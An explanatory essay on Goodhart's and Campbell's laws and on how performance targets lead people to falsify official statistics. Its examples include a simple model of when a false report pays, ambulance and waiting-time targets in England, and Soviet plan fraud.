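# Performance targets and the falsification of official statistics

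## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and official statistics

Official statistics are the figures that governments and other public bodies collect and publish about a country, such as its population, prices, output, debts, crimes and school results. Ministries use them to decide where money goes, and voters, lenders and foreign governments use them to judge how well a government is doing. Some come from a census or sample survey run by a statistical office. Many more come from administrative records, which organisations keep in the course of their own work, such as a police force's log of complaints or a housing office's file of the completion certificates it issues. Social scientists often call official statistics indicators. Many people use that word for any figure about social conditions, but *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator more strictly, as a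 set of statistics that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, such as public safety.

A target is a value of an indicator that somebody must reach or must not exceed, with consequences attached. The *reporter* is the person, office, firm or state that supplies the figure and has to answer for it. The *scorer* is the superior, institution or public body that judges the reporter by that figure.

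The agency that reports a figure usually does the counting itself, because the records are already in its files and a second count by an outsider would cost money. Sometimes a second count is impossible. A citizen's complaint to the police, for instance, leaves no record outside the police station. Figures first collected for another purpose also easily come to be used to judge the people who collect them. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on methods for evaluating public programmes, wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that administrators and agencies in the United States are so closely identified with their programmes that any evaluation of a programme becomes an evaluation of them.

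### Goodhart on monetary control

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. This method depends on a statistical regularity: if the public holds money in a stable proportion to its income at a given interest rate, a central bank can influence spending and prices by controlling the money stock. Economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, had estimated equations for this relationship from past data. In a 1974 Bank study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche quoted a colleague's earlier conclusion that the equations explained the past accurately enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

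By then the equation for the broad money stock was already failing as a guide. In 1971 the British authorities had begun to rely more on interest rates and less on direct limits on bank lending. Banks competed for deposits by paying much better interest, so firms and households held more money than the equation predicted. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper given in 1975 and later reprinted, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

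Other countries had similar trouble. In a first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the oil shock and the property boom might have explained some weakening of the old relationships. But he was struck that, in most countries, the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he argued that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". A bibliography by the Reserve Bank identifies his conference paper as the first to mention what became Goodhart's law.

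Goodhart has called the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Another reason for caution, which he did not give, is that each central bank had chosen the measure with the best record up to that date. The best of several records is partly due to luck, so the chosen measure should then do somewhat worse even if no bank or depositor changes its behaviour. Luck cannot easily explain why the chosen measure ended up worse than the others, but a reaction to the target could.

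In this case, the inference from the money stock to incomes failed, even though nobody misreported anything. The figures themselves could have been correct to the last pound.

### Campbell on social indicators

Campbell came to his version independently and probably earlier. He presented a draft in May 1974 at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, more than a year before the Sydney meeting. He stated what people now call Campbell's law as two "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". First, "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the greater the pressure on people to corrupt it. Second, the same use makes the indicator "more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

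Campbell's police example shows both the corruption of an indicator and the distortion of the process it measures. Some American police departments were held accountable for their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only once they had solved the crime, which made the rate unreliable. Campbell then described a worse effect, drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of other unsolved burglaries, because each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false. The target had changed who went to prison and for how long.

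Campbell also compared voting statistics and census figures in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the votes and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. On this view, whether a figure is falsified depends more on the stakes than on the safeguards, but one city is weak support for that claim, and Campbell himself described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

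### The popular version

Most people know a sentence by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than either text: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an article on the "audit explosion" in British universities, meaning the spread of procedures for evaluating their performance. She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's law outside monetary economics a year earlier.

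Her example was the university examination. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her argument that the more a good result becomes the expectation, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". If nearly every student reaches the expected class of degree, that class no longer separates strong students from weak ones, even if every student worked honestly for it.

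The sentence spread because anyone in a hospital or a school can apply it without knowing what a money-demand equation is. But it is less precise than Goodhart's version, because "ceases" is stronger than his "tend to", a hedge he kept when he returned to the law three decades later (Goodhart, 2006). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observed in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that writers have interpreted the law far more widely than its original form, and they used the name for several distinct ways a metric can fail.

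Strathern's wording also hides the difference between the two laws. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguished Campbell's concern with people who exploit a metric from Goodhart's concern with an inference that fails when the rules change. Goodhart's idea is close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the change. Campbell's law is more relevant to false reporting because it concerns the indicator itself and the activity it measures, whereas Goodhart's concerns the link between the indicator and something else.

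Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, explained how misreporting can nevertheless produce the kind of breakdown that Goodhart had in mind. If *R* is the reported value, *T* the true value and *m* the misstatement, then *R* = *T* + *m*. With no incentive to misreport, *m* is likely to be near zero, so a change in *R* reflects a change in *T*. Once a scorer attaches rewards, a change in *R* mixes changes in *T* and *m*, and the figures from before and after are no longer comparable. If the rewards were there from the start, there is no clean earlier series to compare with.

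### Five responses to one target

Suppose a ministry requires a district housing office to report 100 new homes for the calendar year. Builders there finish 90 in an ordinary year. The office could end up reporting 100 in five ways.

| Response | What happens in the district | Homes reported | New homes finished in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | The office adds ten homes that it knows do not exist | 100 | 90 |
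| Reclassification | The office counts ten renovated flats as new homes | 100 | 90 |
| Time-shifting | The office counts ten homes that builders will finish in January | 100 | 90 |
| Real distortion | Builders put up 100 tiny homes on cheap land where few people want to live | 100 | 100 |
| Honest error | A clerk counts a terrace of ten houses twice without noticing | 100 | 90 |

Four of the rows show the same two numbers, so a ministry that later discovers the shortfall of ten still does not know what went wrong. To find out, it has to check what stands on the ten sites and what the office knew when it signed the report.

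A reporter falsifies a statistic by stating a figure it knows to be untrue. Reclassification instead moves real things across a boundary in the accounts, and the reporter can usually defend the move. Hood and Piotrowska call this "creative categorization" and compare it to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. It is possible because categories have to be described in ordinary language, which leaves room for argument about what counts as a "new home". Using documents, more than a hundred interviews and three case studies, they showed that the practice was easy to find in British public spending and large enough to matter, though three chosen cases cannot show how common it is. They chose Britain partly because its public accounts have a good reputation, so the practice is not confined to badly run states.

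Time-shifting leaves the district that borrows ten homes from January ten short at the start of the new year. If builders again finish 90, only 80 remain to be counted, and the office must borrow 20 to reach 100. The year after, it must borrow 30. Unless output rises or the ministry drops the target, the gap grows until the office can no longer hide it or turns to one of the other methods.

In a case of real distortion, the reported figures are accurate but the target changes how people work in harmful ways. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. An audit of the placements would have found the count accurate.

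Honest errors occur even without a target. The American census missed many young Black men, as Campbell noted, at a time when the count had few political uses. But a target can cause honest mistakes to bias the total. If an office with a target of 100 homes rechecks its files when the total comes to 97 but not when it comes to 103, it will report too many homes on average, even though nobody there has knowingly recorded a false number.

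Real cases often fall into two categories at once. A clerk who knowingly records a house completed in January as completed in December has both time-shifted and falsified. Young (2025), in *Goodharts law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department with a six-month limit on waiting. When the six months run out, the department sends patients back to the specialist for reassessment and restarts the clock. This reclassifies an old case as a new one and also uses a specialist's time on an appointment the patient may not have needed. The story is an anecdote, but it shows that a department can produce good figures with little outright lying.

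One cannot infer from either law which of the five will occur. The collapse that Goodhart described can accompany any of them, or occur without them. Manheim gives an example of the latter in which height goes with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest, so a selector who relies on height alone will do worse than the overall correlation suggests. The size of the effect cannot be inferred either, since Campbell's laws have the form "the more, the more", with no units or threshold. The laws also do not identify the figures that heavy use will leave uncorrupted. Campbell thought the American cost-of-living index "relatively immune to distortion", although he counted it among the figures that had become a regular part of political decisions, and he urged his colleagues to study how the institutions behind such figures were built.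 The outcome in each case depends on what the reporter would gain and risk by making a false report.

### Kinds of target

The gain from falsifying a figure depends partly on the form of the target. Some targets are minimum quotas, such as the 100 homes or the output plan of a Soviet factory. The head of the office may lose a bonus for reporting 99 instead of 100, but may gain nothing for reporting 130, so the temptation to falsify is greatest just below the quota.

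A ceiling instead encourages the reporter to lower the figure by leaving things out, as a euro-area government may do with its deficit. Police forces under pressure to reduce crime have the same incentive. Campbell considered it well documented that President Nixon's campaign against crime mainly affected the records, because officers omitted offences or recorded them as less serious ones.

When officials compete for promotion, as local officials in China do, no fixed figure guarantees success because each official has to beat colleagues. If those colleagues inflate their figures, an honest report looks like poor performance. Some international funds have instead paid for each reported unit. This incentive has no cutoff, since every additional unit earns more money. Campbell's example was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test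 score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

A public score is a published grade or rank, such as a university's place in a league table or a state's place in an international index. Public grades for national AI safety pledges would be another example. A good score improves the reporter's reputation, which may bring investment or goodwill. The reporter may have many readers but no superior to answer to, and the scorer often has no right to inspect the reporter's files.

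Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target often want to show that somebody has met it. They may not intervene when they see the figures being manipulated, so that they can claim a success.

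## When a false report pays

An official considering whether to inflate a figure must weigh the reward against the risk of detection and the effort of sustaining the lie. A simple model of that choice largely explains which officials lie, by how much, and why the form of the target matters.

### Just short of a quota

Let *x* be the true value, such as the number of homes that builders finished in the district, and *r* the number the housing office reports. *T* is the target here, though it was the true value in Hood and Piotrowska's equation. The office receives a reward *B* if it reports *T* or more, and nothing otherwise. If it lies, it faces a fine *F* with probability *p*, so its expected penalty is *pF*. It also loses *c*(*r* − *x*)²/2 by stretching the figure, which covers the forged certificates, the favours owed to whoever signs them and the unease of everyone who knows. Doubling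 the lie quadruples this loss. The constant *c* is higher for figures that are harder to stretch.

An office at or above the target has no reason to lie. An office below it earns nothing from an honest report, and the only lie worth telling is *r* = *T*, since a smaller one brings no reward and a larger one adds cost for nothing. To the office, that lie is worth

*B* − *pF* − *c*(*T* − *x*)²/2.

The lie pays when this is above zero, which means that the cost of stretching is smaller than *B* − *pF*. Solving for the shortfall gives the condition

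*T* − *x* < √(2(*B* − *pF*)/*c*).

If the expected penalty is as large as the reward, no lie pays.

Suppose that *B* is 10, *pF* is 2 and *c* is 1. The right-hand side is √16, so the office hides shortfalls of up to 4 homes. If better auditing raises *pF* to 8, the limit falls to √4, or 2. At a *pF* of 10 it falls to zero. The last two units of extra penalty therefore lower the limit as much as the first six. A ministry that tightens its audits a little and sees little change might wrongly conclude that audits do not work.

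Now take 21 offices with a target of 100, whose true output is 90, 91 and so on up to 110.

| Expected penalty | Shortfalls worth hiding | Offices that falsify | Offices reporting 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 8 | Under 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 11 |

With the lowest penalty, nobody reports 97, 98 or 99, and four offices report exactly 100. Economists use the term bunching for an excess of reports just on the passing side of a target and a shortage just on the failing side. The false reports add six homes to a true total of 2,100, less than 0.3%, so they barely affect the ministry's count of homes. But they raise the number of offices that appear to meet the target from 11 to 14, which is a serious problem if the ministry uses the reports to decide who deserves a bonus.

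Tighter targets usually lead to more falsification, but only up to a point. If the ministry asked for 90 homes, all 21 offices would meet the target honestly. If it asked for 115, even the best office would be five short, and no office would lie unless the ministry also raised the reward for success or the punishment for failure. For the district in the earlier example, which finished 90 homes against a target of 100, a lie of ten homes is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds the expected penalty by more than 50. Large lies therefore require high stakes or a figure that is very easy to falsify. A government just above the euro area's deficit ceiling faces the same calculation, except that it gains by understating its figure.

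### Payment by the unit and promotion contests

Suppose that the ministry instead pays *b* for every home reported. Each invented home earns *b*, while the cost of adding one more grows with the size of the lie, at a rate of *c*(*r* − *x*). The office stops when the two are equal, at *r* − *x* = *b*/*c*. With *b* at 2 and *c* at 1, every office adds two homes, whether it finished 90 or 110. (The total gain from doing so is *b*²/2*c*, here 2, so a larger expected penalty would stop the practice altogether.)

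No number is special under this scheme, so a statistician who looked for bunching in the reports would find none. Every office overstates its output by two homes, but the changes from year to year can still be right, because an office whose output rises from 90 to 93 reports 92 and then 95. The changes are wrong in the year when the payments begin, because every office's reported output rises by two homes more than its actual output.

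This reassuring result depends on all offices being equally good at inflating their figures. Suppose one office finishes 91 homes and has a *c* of 1, while another finishes 90 and has a *c* of 0.5. At a payment of 0.2 per home, they report 91.2 and 90.4, which is the right order. At a payment of 2, they report 93 and 94, so the worse office ranks first. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, in which people differ both in what they would do without any incentive and in their "gaming ability". As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their underlying behaviour.

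In a promotion contest, an official's effective target is the figure they expect their best rival to report. An official who has built 102 homes and expects a rival with 100 to claim 104 has to exaggerate too, and the rival reasons in the same way. If everyone adds the same amount, the ranking is the same as it would be with honest reports, but any official who stops exaggerating alone will fall in the ranking. Because the pressure comes from what officials expect of each other, a rumour of inflated figures may be enough to start it. If a superior subtracts the usual exaggeration from every report, an honest official is even worse off, because their true figure is reduced too.

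### Effort, honesty and next year's target

Suppose now that the office can finish extra homes at short notice as well as invent them, and that real and false homes cost the same apart from the expected penalty for lying. With the same reward of 10 and penalty of 2, an office two homes short builds both, because even a small lie would expose it to the penalty. An office four short does best to build two and invent two, at a total cost of 6, compared with 8 for building all four. An office six short gives up. The same target can lead one office to both build and invent homes in the same year. Offices that only built homes also report exactly 100, so bunching there does not by itself prove that anybody lied.

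The model also assumes that everyone will lie if the gain is large enough. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of English health targets, instead divides public service providers into four types. "Saints" disclose their own failures, as a London hospital trust did in 2000 when it twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme itself. "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but manipulate the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" manipulate data to conceal aims of their own.

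Targets are workable if saints and honest triers make up most of the service and stay that way. Bevan and Hood doubted that they would, because honest managers see gamers collect the rewards and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. In the model, a manager's conscience is part of *c*, which falls as lying becomes normal. Colleagues also affect *c*. If a builder and a surveyor have to sign each false certificate, one objector can raise *c* sharply, but a bonus that all of them share keeps it low.

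Another omission is the effect on next year's target. Ministries often base a new target on the last result, so an office that reports 110 homes may have to deliver 110 again. This ratchet effect gives managers a reason to hold back output or hide it. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet director fulfilled the plan by "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Reports then move towards the target from above as well as from below. The ratchet also discourages lying, because a false 100 this year becomes part of the base for next year. Managers who expect this can argue for an easy target before the year begins, which is safer than lying at the end of it.

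A ministry can avoid the ratchet by giving every office the same fixed target. But as Bevan and Hood point out, this makes the crowding worse, because weak offices strain to reach the target while strong ones can let their work slip to that level without losing anything.

### Rewarding the figure less

A bonus for meeting a quota makes small lies profitable because the whole reward depends on reaching one threshold. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) analyzes contracts in which one side has an uncertain income, dislikes risk, and can falsify the outcome at a cost, while the other side can insure the first against that risk. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents lying sets a payment that is constant over a low range of outcomes and then rises by less than one for one, without any jumps. The best contract overall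 may still allow some falsification, presumably because eliminating it entirely would mean giving up too much insurance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave another reason for weak incentives, which applies even if nobody lies. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and rewarding one draws attention away from the others. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In their model, the harder the rest of a job is to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable part should be, and the best contract can be a fixed wage even when a good objective measure exists. The model also covers cases where people can influence the measure itself, for instance by manipulating accounts. Holmstrom and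 Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

An alternative to a fixed wage is to divide the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then strongly reward the measurable tasks without harming the rest of the work. Dividing work this way is easier in a factory than in a hospital ward.

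*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a scorer who wants an accurate estimate of the true value and must decide how much weight to give a figure that people can manipulate at a quadratic cost, as in the housing model. People differ in gaming ability; if they did not, the scorer could subtract the common exaggeration and lose no information. In a worked example, true values and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. A scorer who takes the figure at face value gives it a weight of 1, while one who keeps revising the weight as people adapt settles at about 0.68. The most accurate policy is to commit in advance to a weight of about 0.59, because people then gain less from manipulation and their figures become more informative.

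The advantage of committing is modest in this example. Their formula gives an average squared error of 1 if the scorer ignores the figures and at least 1 if it takes them at face value. The error is about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 at 0.59, so most of the benefit comes from discounting the figures at all. The commitment is also hard to keep. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the scorer would get a better estimate by using 0.74, so it has a continuing reason to break its promise.

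Frankel and Kartik's scorer cares only about accuracy, but a minister usually also wants the homes built. An incentive too weak to make people lie may also be too weak to get them to do the work. England's health service shows what can happen when a government chooses strong incentives and accepts the risk of false reports.

### Ambulance response times in England

In 2001 the British government began giving each English hospital trust, a local organisation of the National Health Service, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The rating used around 50 targets and indicators, but a few key targets, mainly on waiting times, dominated it. Twelve hospitals received no stars in the first year. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror". Much of the data came from the trusts themselves,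 and nobody audited it systematically. In the model's terms, *B* was large and *p* was small.

The government extended the ratings to ambulance trusts in 2002. The trusts' most demanding key target was to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that three of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, and the worst trust reached 42% of these calls in time. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met it, and the worst reached 68%.

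Some of the response times were false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then looked at the distribution of response times throughout England. If no one had altered the times, the number of calls should decline somewhat unevenly as response times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. The inspectors found signs of correction in about a third of the trusts, with a tall spike at eight minutes in the clearest case.

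To test whether such a break could be chance, they fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the actual count. In most of the cases they judged significant, the count lay outside the range that should contain 95% of results. Another trust had a spike at eight minutes for an innocent reason. Its staff had rounded many of the times they entered by hand, which produced a spike at every whole minute.

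This test is useful because an outsider can run it without visiting an ambulance station, but it needs many reports near the same threshold. An ambulance service produces thousands of them, whereas a government produces one deficit figure a year. Real effort can also cause some bunching, as when a crew drives faster because the eighth minute is approaching, and a researcher who applies the test to the growth rates of Chinese provinces has to rule out a similar last burst of effort. A spike at the target and nowhere else is still fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. A smooth distribution is only weak evidence of honesty, because staff who know about the test can write down 7:20 instead of 7:59.

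False times do not explain all of the improvement. The inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, and Bevan and Hamblin set this against improvements of up to 20% since 1999. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the real gain, because the two maxima may come from different trusts. The comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom is more convincing. Wales had the same target from 1999 but no star ratings. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed each one. Scotland and Northern Ireland also reached fewer than 60% of these patients in time, while England averaged more than 75%. False times that added at most 6% cannot account for a gap of that size. Some trusts also made changes that should have shortened response times. Essex, for example, bought new vehicles and changed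 its staffing.

The 6% covers only the altered times, however. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Trusts also started the clock at different moments. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues had reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hamblin thought these problems of definition were more troubling than the corrected times. A Welsh audit partly reduces the concern about the international comparison, since it found that applying the English categories would have added only 0.6% to the number of category A calls in Wales.

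In *Performance, not theatre*, Schuster, a professor of public management at Oxford, takes a harsher view, arguing that the ambulances produced no more value for citizens and only "looked like they were performing". This goes too far as a description of response times, because it doesn't explain the comparison with Wales and Scotland, but it is harder to dismiss as a judgement about patients. A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland, which Bevan and Hamblin cite, found that 6% of patients survived to leave hospital and estimated that 8% would have done so if crews had reached them within eight minutes, and 10% within five. Faster arrivals should therefore have saved some lives. But the star ratings included no measure of survival, and some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute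 target, and the number of trusts that reached 75% of them in that time stayed at one throughout.

Exposure did not stop the falsification. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust had contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some of this may have been honest error, caused for example by clocks that did not agree. Wiltshire is a clearer case of falsification, because its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls by hand between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier. The service had changed its leadership at least twice since then, so the pressure evidently did not depend on who was in charge.

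The health service eventually changed the target. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, call handlers received more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening, and some new targets covered care after the ambulance journey, such as a stroke patient's scan or treatment.

### Hospital waiting times in England

Hospitals had to keep waits for planned admission within a limit, which fell to 12 months in March 2003 and nine months a year later. By March 2003 the English figures showed almost nobody waiting more than 12 months. The share waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

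Auditors found false figures here as well, but not on a scale that would explain such a difference. Bevan and Hood report that the National Audit Office found nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, and in others the manipulation seemed deliberate. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. The Audit Commission then made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Honest error was much more common than proven misreporting, though spot checks can easily miss falsification that staff have carefully hidden.

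Accident and emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Officially, 96% of patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been. Patients may misremember, or start counting from a different moment than the hospital does. Still, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so an independent source also points to a real improvement, though probably a smaller one than the official figures suggest.

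Hospitals reached the four-hour target partly by methods that no audit of the recorded times would have caught. The British Medical Association found that many had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which left the ambulance service with fewer vehicles to answer other calls.

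The worst documented harm occurred at a major hospital whose reported figure may have been accurate. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this is probably an underestimate.

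## Output quotas in the Soviet Union

In the Soviet Union, nearly every factory, farm and building site had an output target, and the state's plans had the force of law. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the overall priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for each ministry and region, which the ministries and local authorities divided among the factories, farms and offices below them. A factory's quota was usually set as the value of its output in rubles at fixed prices, while farms had to deliver food by weight or volume.

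*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), an archival study of false reports by Soviet managers, argues that most of a manager's aims could be reduced to fulfilling the plan. It cites the economist Joseph Berliner, who had interviewed Soviet emigrants. If monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan, a factory director typically lost a bonus of 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. The rest of the management team shared the rewards, so success also earned the director their loyalty. A director who failed repeatedly could expect reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to their career.

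Managers who fell short of their quotas could add fictitious output to their reports. Russians called these additions *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Because the plan was law, this was a crime, which the authorities called deception of the state.

Soviet managers found it hard to overstate output without help, because a buyer was usually waiting for the goods. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tons and delivers 70, leaving the state purchaser and the factories it supplies 30 tons short. Unlike ambulance patients, who never see the response times that the control room records, buyers of steel know at once when it has not arrived. The steelworks' managers therefore need the buyer to keep quiet.

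### The court and party files

Before the Soviet archives opened, researchers had to rely on emigrants and a censored press. Harrison instead used two sets of internal records. The first came from the enforcement of a secret government decree against *pripiski*, issued in July 1946. The courts held 160 trials between that October and the following June, and the justice ministries of the Soviet republics sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. The summaries cover about three quarters of the cases in the smaller republics that reported, but only a quarter of Russia's 121, perhaps the more serious or complicated ones.

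The second set came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. In the late 1950s it received more than 10,000 petitions a year and took up about 1,000. Harrison found files on only 101 complaints of plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, and investigators considered 88 proven. Nobody knows how the commission chose these cases. Some cases it mentioned in a 1961 report are missing from the files.

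| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average number accused per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Most people in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Median fraud as a share of the plan | 22% | 16% |
| Average loss to the state, in rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |

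For comparison, an average state employee earned about 570 rubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. The percentages are hard to interpret because few files state them and because they sometimes refer to the plan for a single month. A factory that falsely reported a fifth of one month's output had falsified less than 2% of the year's.

Managers tended to claim just enough to meet the plan. In the 16 party cases that record the claimed result, every claim was at least 100% of the plan, and the median was 100.9%. The model of the housing office predicts this pattern for any quota with a single threshold, and the ratchet effect gave managers another reason not to claim more.

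### Four ways to meet a plan on paper

Harrison sorts the party investigations into four methods, which differ mainly in how many outsiders had to cooperate.

The safest form of falsification was to keep hidden reserves. Managers hoarded materials, equipment and even workers without the planners' knowledge, and used them when supplies failed. They then reported real output but understated the inputs. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with undeclared equipment, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan exaggerated its yields in 1958 by leaving some of its fields out of the accounts. Only five of the cases involve hidden reserves. In all five, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider reported abuses such as corruption or nepotism.

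Managers who expected to catch up later could count the next month's output towards the current month's plan. On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, told Moscow that it had completed its August plan. It actually did so on 15 September, and so at the end of September it still had 44% of that month's tanks to finish. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to finish them by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% for September, which it did not achieve until 15 October. Meanwhile, the minister congratulated the director on third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, which is probably how the control commission found out.

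This borrowing was both time-shifting and falsification. The factory was 15 days late both times, so its debt was not growing, but it could clear the debt only by producing well above the plan for a month. Harrison counts 21 cases of borrowing, nearly all in industry. The buyer had to sign for goods that had not arrived, and usually did so to keep the supplier's goodwill. In his 2016 account, Harrison adds that the supplier could threaten to treat an uncooperative buyer even worse in future.

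A manager with no prospect of catching up might lie and hope to change jobs before anyone noticed. In the last days of 1960, the leaders of Cheliabinsk accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks without floors, plaster, running water or heating. Some had no roofs. More than half of the year's housing plan was reported as completed in December, as in the two previous years, and repairs to the homes added in 1959 cost 11 million rubles. The city's executive had also cut its own building plan for 1959, failed to complete the reduced plan properly, and shared out a bonus of a million rubles for success. Residents of the unfinished flats, who received none of the bonus, made the scandal public. The files contain 15 such simple frauds. In one, a transport depot invented journeys for its drivers.

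The largest schemes were joint ventures between seller and buyer, 23 in all, almost all in farming. In November 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes. Local leaders gave them receipts for 2,000 tons that the farms would supposedly store until spring, and the state procurement office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. If the farms did not deliver the potatoes, they had to buy them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. In the spring there were no potatoes, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles. On paper the farms had met their delivery plan and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went without the food.

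Other farms delivered real goods that had already been delivered once. In 1958 officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these products to the state as their own. They collected only 1.5 tons, against a plan of 38.4 tons, and lost money because shop prices were higher than the state's buying price.

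Another 31 cases are too thinly described to classify. (The numbers add up to more than 88 because some managers used several methods.)

### Why superiors joined in and investigators forgave

The people best placed to expose a false report often gained from it. A regional party secretary had to report that the region's factories and farms were meeting their plans, and won promotion or avoided criticism by doing so. The secretary both judged the factory director's performance and reported to Moscow, so the same lie helped them both. Managers' superiors in the local party, local government or ministry made up about a fifth of the people accused in the party investigations, but only about 5% of those accused in the trials. Harrison interprets this as a sign that prosecutors were more cautious with more senior suspects.

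Collusion was risky, since each accomplice might talk. Harrison argues that rings of three to five people were best at escaping detection. Members of smaller rings could not cover for each other in every role, and larger rings were hard to hold together. He infers this from a shortage of medium-sized rings among the trials and, less clearly, among the party cases. The evidence is thin. The three size groups he describes for the trials add up to 48 cases, not 59. He also tests the sizes against a smooth curve, which small whole numbers may fail to fit for reasons unrelated to concealment.

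Studies by Nicholas Lampert, which Harrison cites, found that whistle-blowers usually complained to distant authorities about people they worked with every day, and that retaliation was normal. Colleagues saw them as spies and disliked them. A 1947 law on theft of state property made it a crime not to report other people's offences, which suggests that few people reported them willingly.

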